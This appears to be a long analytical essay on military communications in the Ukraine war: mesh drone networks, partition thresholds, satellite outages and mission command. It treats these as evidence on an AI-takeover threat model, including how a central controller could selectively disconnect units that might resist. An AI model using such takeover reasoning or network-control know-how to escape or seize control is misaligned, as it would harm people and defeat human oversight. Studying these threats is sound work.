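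Sending each bit slowly protects the order from jamming. A short message sent at full speed has no extra processing gain, though it is easier to repeat and more likely to fit into a gap in the jamming. The radio must therefore be able to change its rate. Campbell and colleagues designed theirs to slow down in steps as jamming increased, so that it would carry less data but do so reliably. They suggested encoding the most important information for the lowest rate.

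At 100 bits a second, a link carries 6,000 bits in a minute, or about 80 Link 16 words. That is enough for an order to attack or an order to stop, since the second needs no more data than the first.

The operator would struggle to know when to send the order to stop, because a small still picture of 100,000 bits would take almost 17 minutes to arrive at this rate. The drone could instead send a few words about what it has found, but the operator would have to trust its description, which would be wrong if the drone's software had mistaken a fire engine for a missile launcher.

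Jamming can thus block the video a person needs to supervise an attack while leaving enough of the link to order one. This makes jamming less likely to defeat a central controller who doesn't care about mistakes, because that controller has less need for the video.

The risk of detection can create the same imbalance without jamming. A drone that stops transmitting gives the enemy no signal to locate, but it can still receive. Headquarters could keep sending it new targets without seeing what it did with the last one.

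## How battlefield mesh networks hold together, split and rejoin

When a jammer or a hill blocks the link between two radios, a third radio within range of both may be able to relay the message. Link 16 allows this, but planners have to assign the relay its time slots in advance. A mesh network, or mobile ad hoc network, has no fixed hub. Every radio, or node, can relay for the others, and the radios set the routes automatically as they move.

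An enemy therefore has to break many links to split a mesh. A large mesh can lose half its links and keep most of its radios connected, but losing another quarter can break it into many disconnected groups.

### From the first hello to a repaired route

Most designs begin with each radio broadcasting a short "hello" every second or two that lists the other radios it has recently heard. If radio A receives a hello from B that lists A, the link works in both directions. Without this check, A might choose a relay that can't hear it, since a jammer often blocks only one direction.

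The radios then need routes to destinations beyond their neighbours. In a table-driven design, each radio regularly sends its list of neighbours to the whole network, so every radio can calculate in advance where to send a packet next. In an on-demand design, A broadcasts a request only when it has something to send to F. Each radio passes the request on once and records which neighbour it came from. When the request reaches F, a reply travels back along that path to establish the route. The on-demand design saves transmissions when few radios have anything to send, but the first message has to wait until a route is found.

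The route with the fewest hops between radios isn't always the best. Suppose radio A's direct link to radio F delivers one packet in five, so a packet needs five transmissions on average. If A sends through radio B instead, over two links that each deliver nine packets in ten, a packet needs only about 2.2 transmissions. Many designs therefore compare expected transmissions instead of counting hops.

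Each packet carries its destination address and a limit on how many hops it can make. A relay looks up the next radio in its routing table, sends the packet and waits for an acknowledgement. If two relays have conflicting tables, they may pass a packet back and forth until it reaches its hop limit and is dropped.

A relay treats a link as broken when acknowledgements stop or several hello messages in a row fail to arrive. It then tries another neighbour or sends an error message back so that the sender can search for a new route. If hellos are sent every two seconds and a link is declared broken after three misses, a relay that depends on hellos alone needs about six seconds to detect the break. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* gives the Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, a top speed of about 500 km/h, at which it could fly more than 800 metres in that time. Sending hellos more often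 would shorten the delay but use more of the network's capacity.

### Messages that wait for a link

Ordinary routing needs a complete path when a packet is sent, and a relay with no onward route soon discards the packet. With store-and-forward delivery, the relay keeps the packet until a link appears, perhaps after the relay itself has moved.

Two infantry companies might be in neighbouring valleys, with a hill between them. A supply drone passes over the first company at 10:00 and over the second at 10:20. It can collect a message from the first and deliver it 20 minutes later, although the companies never had a working path between them. The second company can't reply until a drone flies the other way, so if none does, it can receive orders but not answer them.

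A relay can improve the odds of delivery by copying a message to every radio that comes within range, but the copies fill up memory and airtime, so designers often limit their number. The sender also has to decide how long a message stays valid. An order to shell a bridge at noon should expire before friendly troops cross it, while an order to cease fire should stay valid for much longer because it may still save lives when it arrives late.

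Planned gaps in communication are easier to manage because commanders can decide beforehand who has authority during them. Chan and colleagues give the examples of a drone flying beyond line of sight and a unit cutting its own connections to stay hidden.

When two parts of a mesh meet again, the radios detect each other through hello messages, update their routes and start passing on stored messages. Security software can waste much of a short contact. AFCEA's *C2 Superiority in an Era of Technological Competition*, by two US Navy officers and a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, criticises the military's use of Transport Layer Security, the standard protection for web traffic. Transport Layer Security needs several exchanges to reconnect after a break, which hardly matters in an office but causes repeated delays on an unstable radio link. The article recommends Messaging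 Layer Security, a newer standard whose protection survives a lost connection.

Store-and-forward delivery can't help with live video or with steering a drone, but it is enough for a controller who plans hours ahead.

### The price of relaying

A radio on a single channel usually can't receive and transmit at once, so sending a message over two hops takes twice the airtime of one hop. In a longer chain, each transmission also interferes with nearby radios. If only one radio in three can transmit at any moment, the chain carries at most a third of what a single link could.

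Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out how the problem grows with the size of the network. They considered $n$ identical, stationary radios at random positions, each able to transmit at $W$ bits a second and each sending to a random destination. Apart from a constant factor, the rate available to each radio is:

$$\frac{W}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

Short hops let many pairs of radios transmit at once without interfering, but a message then needs more hops to cross the network. Each radio therefore spends most of its airtime relaying other radios' packets. Growing from 100 radios to 10,000 cuts the capacity available to each radio about 14-fold, although the network's total capacity rises about sevenfold.

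Real units do better than this if they communicate mostly with their neighbours, and worse if everyone reports to one headquarters. If 1,000 radios send to a headquarters that can receive 1 Mbit/s, each gets at most 1,000 bits a second, however good the routing is. That is enough for positions and short texts but far too little for video. Sending one order from headquarters to everybody uses much less capacity, because each radio needs to repeat it only once. As a mesh grows, a central controller can therefore still send orders long after it has lost the ability to monitor the whole force.

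Routing information also takes up capacity. If 20 radios each send an update and every radio repeats every update, one round takes 400 transmissions. With 200 radios it takes 40,000. Better designs let only a few radios repeat each update. On-demand designs avoid these rounds, but every broken route can set off a new search for a route, so jamming increases their routing traffic while reducing the capacity to carry it.

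Shorter hops also make each link harder to jam, since the signal arrives stronger. Michael Bohnert of RAND, a US research organisation, told the Kyiv Independent (*'Very difficult to defeat'*) that designers therefore have to trade range against resilience. Halving the distance between relays doubles the number of hops over a given route.

A relay has to transmit, which lets an enemy locate it. Russia used four relays on towers in Belarus to control drones over western Ukraine, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government. He says in LB.ua's *Відключення ретрансляторів у Білорусі скасує для РФ можливість онлайн-керування дронами* (2026) that Ukrainian forces find such relays by taking bearings on their signals from several places, including from drones, and then identify the towers visually from aircraft. According to Фокус's *ВС РФ превращают "Шахеды"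 в FPV-дроны и видят, куда летят*, he has also said that a Russian drone can leave its modem off until it is near the target. This makes the drone harder to detect, but it can't relay for other drones while its modem is off.

### Why the split can be sudden

The simplest model of a large network ignores geography and makes a link between any two radios equally likely. Let $c$ be the average number of links per radio and $S$ the share of radios in the largest connected part. A radio is outside that part only if none of its links leads there, which has probability $e^{-cS}$. So:

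$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

When $c$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $S = 0$, meaning that no connected part contains a substantial share of a very large network. Suppose a network starts with four links per radio and loses links at random:

| Links lost | Average links per radio, $c$ | Share in the largest part, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 75% | 1 | No large connected part |

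In a network of 1,000 radios, about 20 start outside the largest connected part, and most of those have no links at all. Losing half the links cuts off about 180 more. Losing another quarter of the original links brings the network to $c = 1$ and breaks up the remaining 800. The largest fragment would still contain roughly 100 radios, but in a bigger network the largest fragment would be a smaller share of the total.

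When such a network has lost half its links, 80% of its radios are still connected, so counting connected radios understates the damage. The average number of links per radio would be a better warning.

Radios on real ground need more links than the simpler model suggests, because links depend on distance. If A can reach both B and C, B and C are probably close enough to reach each other. That third link makes the group sturdier but doesn't connect it to anyone new. In simulations that place radios at random on a flat plain, all with the same circular range, a large connected part appears only at about 4.5 links per radio. With an average of four links, 98% of the radios in the simpler model are connected, but those on the plain form only separate fragments.

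Connecting every radio takes a still higher average number of neighbours, roughly the natural logarithm of the number of radios. For 1,000 radios that is about seven, and somewhat more in practice because radios at the edge have fewer neighbours.

Terrain and the layout of units can matter more than the average number of links per radio. Two companies might each have 20 radios, with every radio in range of the others in its company, and a single drone connecting the two companies. The average is then about 19 links, far above every threshold here, yet shooting down the drone splits the network in half. According to AFCEA, special operations groups working in Ukraine and Poland had a similar problem. When their satellite links failed, they tried ad hoc networks, but these can't reach across a mountain, so the groups remained cut off from one another.

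A single line of relays is the most fragile layout. If five drones must relay a signal in sequence and each has a 90% chance of surviving, the chain works 59% of the time. Bohnert describes a better arrangement to the Kyiv Independent, with three or four parallel lines that can pass signals between them "almost like a checkerboard". With three drones at each of the five positions, each able to reach all three at the next, the network works 99.5% of the time. If each drone has only a 50% chance of surviving, the single chain works 3% of the time and the checkerboard 51%.

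### Mesh radios over Ukraine

Russia uses mesh radios in combat on a large scale in its long-range drones. The Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, originally flew to fixed coordinates with no link to an operator. According to CSIS, Gerans first carried mesh modems in the summer of 2025, and all series had them by early 2026. Some drones flew in circles to relay commands deeper into Ukraine.

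Recovered equipment confirms that Russian drones have carried mesh modems made by Xingkai Technology in Shenzhen, though sources disagree about the model. OSMP (2025), an open database of munitions, has photographs of one from a downed Gerbera, a cheap foam drone that Russia uses as a decoy and for reconnaissance. It was labelled an HX-50 industrial modem, but Ukrainian military sources identified it as Xingkai's XK-F358. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider later examined a modem from another Gerbera and concluded that it was a different model, the XK F-359, which Ukrainian military intelligence had mistaken for the XK-F358. Інше ТВ's *Китай постачає РФ mesh-модеми для "Гераней" та "Гербер" і знає, для чого* (2026) reports that a Xingkai employee sent a matching manual and video to an investigator posing as a Russian military supplier.

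Proving that an operator was steering a particular drone is harder. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* cites a reported strike on a moving train near Korosten in December 2025, about 80 km from the Belarusian border. A drone that could only fly to fixed coordinates would be very unlikely to hit a moving train. The strike alone doesn't prove live control, because computer vision might guide the last part of an attack, and CSIS reports that at least one camera model found on Gerans has it built in. But Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told Reuters that operators can change the route and altitude of the newer jet-powered drones in flight, according to NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*. Together with the cameras and modems from the wreckage, this evidence makes a strong case that at least some of the drones are under live control.

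The best estimate of range comes from KI Insights, a Kyiv think tank. dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* reports its finding that Russian operators can control drones and receive video at about 150 to 175 km, roughly twice the distance of a year earlier. Its example is a July 2026 strike on a gas condensate facility in Poltava region, about 125 km from Russian-controlled territory. KI Insights considers the method better suited to fixed targets than to fast-moving ones because the video delay can grow with each relay. Mark Hay, who runs the defence company Melrose Networks, told Kyiv Independent that the XK-F358 supports up to 63 hops, but delay and falling data rates would make live control impractical well before that.

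Beskrestnov is the source for much of what Ukrainian media report about the Russian mesh, including the claim that if Ukraine shot down 80% of the drones, the rest could still relay. That can be true only of a very dense network. If the losses were random, each surviving drone would keep about a fifth of its neighbours, so on the flat-plain model it would need about 23 neighbours beforehand to stay above the threshold of 4.5. Фокус gives the modems a range of 100 km or more. At 100 km, about 430 modem-carrying drones spread evenly over Ukraine would have about 23 neighbours each. The invoice that the investigators received was for 500 modems at about $2.87 million, enough to equip one such attack.

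Russia launches hundreds of drones in a night, and fewer would be needed if they flew close together along one route. Ground stations with internet connections would also help. But drones that fly low have a much shorter radio range, and Ukrainian gunners don't choose their targets at random. If they can tell which aircraft is the relay, they may need to shoot down only that one. Beskrestnov describes such a case in Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types onto one Mesh*. Russian operators controlled Molniyas, small attack drones, through a Gerbera. He advised shooting down the Gerbera, after which the Molniyas would "fall on their own". The two types had modems from the same manufacturer on the same frequency band, and only a licensing restriction had previously kept them from connecting.

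His account of a drone strike on the headquarters of Ukraine's security service in Kyiv is less certain. He believes the drone may have connected to a Russian mesh relay on the ground inside the city, because no other Shaheds were in the air to pass on the signal. Hay told the Kyiv Independent that a radio on a rooftop or in an apartment could relay the signal over an ordinary internet connection. That makes the explanation possible, but a captured relay would be stronger evidence.

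Ukraine is trying to catch up. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech*, Beskrestnov argues that the country needs its own modems that can control drones 300 to 400 km away, because Western ones cost too much.

The relays in Belarus show how much can depend on one well-placed node. A tower near the border town of Slavutych was about 140 km from Kyiv, according to LB.ua, compared with about 210 km from Russian territory. Beskrestnov says such a relay has a range of up to 200 km, so the tower brought Kyiv within reach. Ukrainian forces had already destroyed the Belarusian network once, and Russia rebuilt it. After President Volodymyr Zelensky gave Belarus a week to remove the relays, they stopped transmitting on June 22, 2026. 24 Канал's *Из Беларуси в Киев* reports that by September, Ukraine's border service was saying Belarus had again begun helping Russia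 with such equipment.

Beskrestnov expected the attacks to continue without the relays. Russian operators would no longer be able to scout for air defences or chase locomotives over western Ukraine, but the drones would still fly to their stored coordinates.

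## Whether military networks have fragmented in recent wars and exercises

Russian drones lost one route into western Ukraine when the relays in Belarus stopped transmitting. The networks that connect units with their headquarters usually have more backups, because armies also use satellites, cables, mobile phones and ordinary radios. An enemy has to break all of these at once to split such a force into groups that can't communicate.

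The cause of a communications failure affects how long it lasts. A jammed link recovers when the jammer stops or moves away, but a cyberattack can leave equipment unusable after the attack ends. Engineers can repair a technical fault once they find it, while a provider's restriction lasts until the provider lifts it. The reply to the worry about an AI takeover is about enemy action, so jamming and cyberattacks test it most directly. Faults and restrictions mainly show how a force copes without a link.

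The war in Ukraine has produced examples of all four. Three of the cases below involve Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, or Starshield, its military version.

| What broke | Cause | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat satellite modems, February 2022 | Cyberattack | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including most of those active in Ukraine | Days for the network, weeks for many modems |
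| Ukrainian front-line communications, 2022 | Jamming | Some units | Intermittent |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Software fault | The whole front | About two and a half hours |
| Starlink terminals in Russian hands, February 2026 | Provider's decision, at Ukraine's request | Unregistered terminals in Ukraine | Still in force a month later |
| Ukrainian Starshield terminals, October 2026 | US government order, according to officials | Terminals moving above a speed limit | About ten days |

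### A cyberattack and a jammed brigade

The US company Viasat provides satellite internet in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. Its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two attacks on the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022. Shortly after 5 a.m. in Kyiv, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. In the 45 minutes after about 6:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network.

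The intruder entered through a misconfigured gateway that administrators used to log in remotely, and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. The intruder then sent ordinary management commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory. CyberScoop reports that this disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems.

Neither the satellite nor its ground stations were damaged, and Viasat fully stabilized the network within several days, but customers whose modems had lost the data in their memory still could not connect. Viasat repaired some modems over the air and said that a factory reset would restore the rest. Rob Joyce, the US National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the modems had to go back to the factory, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). By March 30, Viasat had shipped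 nearly 30,000 replacement modems and was still supplying more.

It is less clear how much the attack on KA-SAT hurt Ukraine's army. Contracts that Reuters reviewed show that Ukrainian military and police units used the network. Viasat says the attack didn't affect the government users it managed directly. Both can be true, because Viasat sold most of its service through independent distributors.

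Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean military communications. He later rejected that reading in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the army relied mainly on land lines, with satellites as a backup, so commanders could still coordinate their forces. Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once the Russians jammed their radios. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too few Viasat terminals for the loss to have a huge effect, and that mobile networks stayed up. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also concluded that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

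Zhora had an interest in playing down the damage, but the small number of terminals is a good reason to believe him. Even so, some forward units may have lost their only backup.

Jamming did more harm to at least one brigade. Zero Day cites a Washington Post report that Russian jamming at times left Ukrainian leaders with no link to front-line soldiers. Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded the 1st Tank Brigade, told the Post that military communications were "completely paralyzed". In response, commanders travelled to their troops to give orders in person.

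This is the clearest case here of enemy jamming that partitioned part of a force, and it also shows how simple a repair can be. A commander who drives between battalions can tell each one where to be in the morning. He can't redirect artillery fire this way, and he is out of contact with the other battalions while he is on the road.

### One software fault, the whole front

By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals, which its forces valued partly because they had resisted Russian jamming. Starlink also has thousands of satellites, so losing a few would have little effect on a terminal.

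At 10:41 p.m. on July 24, 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down across the entire front, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). He reported it working again by about 1:05 a.m. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core of the network. Each terminal had many routes through the satellites, but every route depended on that software.

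Drone crews lost their video feeds. Brovdi wrote that units carried out combat missions without the feeds and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests that Dmitriev's claim is too strong, at least for a single night, because losing the video made attacks harder to direct and check but didn't stop all of them.

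The absence of a disaster that night also doesn't show that Ukraine could have coped with a week-long outage. Russian commanders had no warning, so they couldn't plan an assault around it. The outage was global, and Russian troops were using Starlink widely, according to Ukrainian officials, so it probably cut off both armies at the same time.

### Russia loses its terminals

Russian troops had obtained their terminals on the grey market and used thousands of them, according to Ukrainian officials cited by Reuters. Some terminals flew on drones. Russian military bloggers said that in January 2026 these drones hit supply vehicles up to 50 km behind the front.

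Ukraine and SpaceX cut this access in stages. By January 31, Ukraine had introduced a speed limit that blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider. Two days later, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "white list" of registered terminals. SpaceX disabled all the others on February 4, according to Kyiv Post, or on February 5, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time.

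Kyiv Post reports that a Ukrainian unit intercepted a Russian soldier complaining that his side was down to "radios, cables and pigeons". In The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian drone pilots now had to report by radio, and that he could intercept their messages. The pilots could still talk to their units, but no longer privately, and they could not send live video.

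The Starlink shutdown affected infantry differently. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, said in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026) that Russian units no longer understood what was happening to their left and right. RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026) reports that the head of Estonia's military intelligence also said Russian coordination had slowed and attacks had become less intense. But he attributed this partly to Moscow's restrictions on Telegram, a messaging app that its soldiers used. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that neither Starlink nor Telegram was ever a formal part of Russia's military communications. The disruptions broke an unofficial network that soldiers had built to make up for weaknesses in the official one, which remained in place.

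According to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023. Stupak said that Russia's loss of Starlink was one of several causes and that the gains were not a turning point. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the land as contested rather than liberated.

Many of the details come from interested parties. Beskrestnov, who called the cut-off a "catastrophe" for Russia, advises the minister who arranged it. Russia's defence ministry said the disruption was limited. Complaints from pro-war Russian bloggers are more persuasive, because the bloggers had reason to prefer good news. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also reports that data from the internet company Cloudflare showed Starlink activity falling after the restrictions. That makes it likely that many terminals went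 offline, but internet traffic can't show which units lost contact with their headquarters.

Russia began to rebuild its communications within days. OSW reports that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications until February 9, when Beskrestnov said that mass deliveries of Russian satellite terminals had begun. UNN's *Russian troops are looking for alternatives to Starlink at the front* (2026) reports that he listed other substitutes, including mobile phone technology and long-range Wi-Fi, but he said none worked for the most forward positions or for drone crews on the move. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia had too few satellites to cover the whole front and that connections were often unstable. Some Russians suggested putting mesh radios on drones, but most drones can stay in the air for only a few hours.

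The Wi-Fi links were quick and cheap to build, but they left Russia's repaired network easier to partition than before. ETN's *Venäjä yrittää korvata Starlinkin Wi-Fi-silloilla* explains that they use directional antennas on tall masts, each within sight of the next, to cover tens of kilometres. A Starlink terminal communicates directly with a satellite and doesn't need a local tower. The masts are easy to find and destroy, and Beskrestnov thought that losing one tower could bring down data traffic along a wide stretch of the front.

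Russia took most of the year to field a fuller replacement for Starlink. In February 2026, it had built only 16 satellites for Rassvet, its planned equivalent, and didn't expect to launch them until later that year. By November, it was using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in Flynn (2026), *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*.

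SpaceX made the decision, but at Ukraine's request. A force that depends on a foreign company can therefore lose its links without being jammed, if its enemy persuades the company to cut them.

### A speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine kept its own drones connected during SpaceX's restrictions of early 2026 because its terminals had access to Starshield's protocols, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). But that access left the drones dependent on a service that the US government controls.

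*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how, from the spring, Ukrainian drones used SpaceX's satellites to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. In mid-October the drones began to lose their connections in flight. Meduza reports that the speed limit for staying connected was 160 km/h on October 14, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, and then rose again. Another account cites a Ukrainian defence ministry source who put the limit at 160 km/h on October 15. On October 24 the ministry said that terminals were working at more than 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

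Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. At the time, President Donald Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official denied that Trump had requested the limits, and the White House didn't say whether anyone else there had. Musk said only the US military or the president could decide on limits for Starshield.

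The restriction caused several Ukrainian operations to fail. It also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Shaheds, so it weakened both Ukraine's attacks and the defence of its cities.

A speed limit on terminals wouldn't have disconnected a headquarters, because its terminals stand still. A limit of 160 km/h wouldn't disconnect trucks either, but a limit of 60 km/h could disconnect a truck on a good road. Whoever set the limit was therefore choosing which parts of Ukraine's forces stayed in contact.

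Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink coverage over certain areas of Ukraine in 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive.

### Taking the satellites away

Armies can test themselves against such losses before a war. The US Army's task force for southern Europe and Africa trains with Kenya, Tanzania and other partners. Lieutenant Colonel Vernon Logan, who serves on its communications staff, reports in *Beyond SATCOM* (2026) that communications and cyber teams consistently observed jamming, attempts to overload networks and other abnormal activity. He considers tactical radios the most reliable way to keep control of a force when satellite links fail.

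Simulated cyberattacks in exercises showed that false signals and interference could degrade radios too. Radios from different countries also failed to work together unless the partners had agreed on encryption and signal formats in advance. If a multinational force lost its satellites, each country might therefore be able to reach only its own troops.

Logan wants exercises to include periods when units may use only radio, and twice-yearly tests in which an opposing team can jam and hack the network. Results from such tests would be valuable, but his paper gives no figures for how often links failed or how long they took to recover. It also presents his own views rather than the Army's.

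The most detailed analysis of the links between services is Nissen and Gallup's *Art and Science of JADC2 Conceptualization from a Navy Perspective* (2022), a Naval Postgraduate School study of an invented crisis rather than an exercise. In the scenario, a powerful country rehearses a blockade of an island, and a US task force responds with a carrier group, a separate group of warships, an Air Force wing and Marines. The study lists who needs to communicate with whom, removes all satellite communications and works out what would remain.

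About ten of some 25 necessary links fail. The failed links all connect headquarters or groups of ships that are too far apart for line-of-sight radio. The joint commander loses contact with the naval, air and land commanders directly below. The naval commander loses contact with both groups of ships, and the groups lose contact with each other. Aircraft can still communicate with one another, and ships with their own aircraft, when they are within sight. The air commander keeps contact with the Air Force wing because they share a base on land.

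Nissen and Gallup conclude that operations within each service suffer much less than joint ones. For example, the ships and the air base can no longer exchange flight plans. Their list of surviving links suggests a workaround that they don't pursue. The air commander can reach an Air Force radar plane, which can reach a Navy radar plane, which can reach the carrier. If each passed messages on, ten of the 13 headquarters, ships and aircraft on the list would remain connected as long as both planes were up and in range. The joint, naval and land commanders would still be cut off, and the ships and the air base would lose contact when the Air Force plane landed.

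The study also compares two task forces with the same surviving links, one that expected to lose its satellites and one that didn't. In the prepared force, commanders have issued instructions for this situation in advance, so Navy and Air Force pilots coordinate directly when they meet in the air. In the unprepared force, the pilots could talk to each other, but the services find it too risky to operate together in the same airspace, so they fight separately.

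Nissen and Gallup reached these results by reasoning rather than measurement, and they left out many classified details. They also assumed that every satellite link would fail at once. Their study shows what a US force would lose if that happened, but not how likely an enemy is to cause it.

### Lasting breaks or repaired ones

These cases support the claim that links will break in war, but they give much less support to the idea that a force will stay broken into isolated pieces. Starlink came back within hours in 2025, and Starshield within about ten days in 2026. After the Viasat attack, Ukraine's commanders still had land lines and mobile phones. Russia lost its terminals permanently but began fielding substitutes in less than a week.

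The case for lasting breaks is strongest at the front. In February 2026, Russia's most forward positions and mobile drone crews had no working substitute for Starlink, while headquarters further back could use cables, masts and older satellites. Some of those forward troops still had radio, so a typical result was a force that could pass orders but not video, as one would expect given that video needs a higher data rate.

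This evidence is limited because repair was easier than it might be in a war between the United States and China. Nobody destroyed Starlink's satellites, for example, and SpaceX's engineers could work on the 2025 fault without being attacked. An enemy that kept striking satellites, cables and headquarters together could leave a force in something like the condition that Nissen and Gallup describe.

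The other reason is that the public evidence is poor. To show that a force had partitioned, we would need to know how many units lost every route at the same time and for how long, and none of these accounts gives those figures. Reuters couldn't establish how many Russian terminals SpaceX had switched off. Armies have good reason to keep such information secret, since an enemy could use it to learn which attacks had worked. Brief failures that soldiers fixed themselves are also less likely to make the news than a cut-off along the whole front, so published cases probably overstate the usual size and length of breaks.

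The causes of the breaks fit the reply less well than their duration does. In the reply, an enemy attacks the network from outside and so weakens whoever controls it from the centre. Only the jamming of Khoda's brigade fits this description. The other four breaks came through the centre of the network: an intruder used Viasat's management system, Starlink's core software failed, SpaceX applied its white list, and somebody in Washington ordered a speed limit.

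Anyone who took over such a system could keep the units that obeyed them online and disconnect the ones that might resist. A soldier whose terminal went dead could not easily tell a deliberate disconnection from an ordinary fault.

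## Mission command: how human units act when cut off

When Russian jamming silenced the radios of Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade, its commanders drove to their troops to give orders. A unit that nobody can reach by road has to wait or decide for itself. Armies use mission command to prepare people to make such decisions. A commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate.

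Mission command is meant to keep cut-off units doing what the centre wanted. This weakens the reply to the takeover worry, which depends on the centre losing control of units that decide for themselves. Mission command protects against a takeover only if the people in those units would notice an improper purpose and refuse to serve it.

### From Prussia to the current US manual

The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder promoted the idea as chief of staff, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. Under *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", a commander gave subordinates a goal, resources and a time frame, and they chose the method.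 They had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions.

Mission command developed partly because communications were slow. Under US Army regulations from 1905, officers were to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change in the meantime.

The manual's model of a good order is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left Sherman free to do this in his own way, but asked to see his plan. In his reply, Sherman added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The exchange let Grant check, while they could still write to each other, that Sherman had understood the purpose.

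In the current US version of mission command, the commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The intent sets the limits of disciplined initiative, which is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation and then act to achieve its purpose. Subordinates who can't reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer fit and report later.

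The Army wants units to have more freedom in some operations than in others. An air assault needs tight control while the helicopters fly in and land, because many units have to coordinate their movements. A pursuit needs much less control. Lyle quotes Colonel Clinton Hinote, who places nuclear operations at the centralised extreme and counterinsurgency at the decentralised one.

The manual's best-known illustration is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, tore down communications lines and set up roadblocks, and the most exaggerated German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The Army credits these groups with much of the operation's success, which is probably generous, since a whole army was landing by sea at the same time. But the groups acted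 alike without any communication between them, because they had the same training and knew the operation's purpose.

### A hill, a river and a dead radio

*Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports an example from General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff. An officer has orders to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but arrives to see that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to take Hill 102 without calling back for permission.

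Suppose a company receives a fuller order that also sets limits: "Seize Hill 101 by noon, to destroy the mortar team that is shelling our supply road. Don't cross the river, because our artillery will fire on the far bank." The company's radio then fails at ten o'clock.

| What the company finds | If the order was only "seize Hill 101" | If the order gave the purpose and the limit |
|---|---|---|
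| The mortars are on Hill 101 | It attacks | It attacks |
| They have moved to Hill 102, on the near bank | It takes an empty hill | It attacks Hill 102 |
| They have moved across the river | It takes an empty hill | It stays on the near bank and warns drivers off the road |
| The mortar team has surrendered | It takes the hill anyway | It guards the prisoners and tries to report |

The longer order is useful in all four cases, although the commander who wrote it may have foreseen only the first. But a commander can write limits only for known dangers. And if headquarters cancelled the artillery fire at eleven, the company would still stay on the near bank, because it couldn't know that the reason for the limit no longer applied.

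### What a cut-off unit cannot have

The company's problem has an exact counterpart in computing. Eric Brewer proposed the CAP theorem in 2000, as Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, recount, and they proved a formal version two years later. The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* states it for data that several computers store and update over an unreliable network. Such a system can't guarantee all three of these properties:

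- Consistency: every computer behaves as if there were a single, up-to-date copy of the data.
- Availability: every request eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its other guarantees even when the network loses messages.

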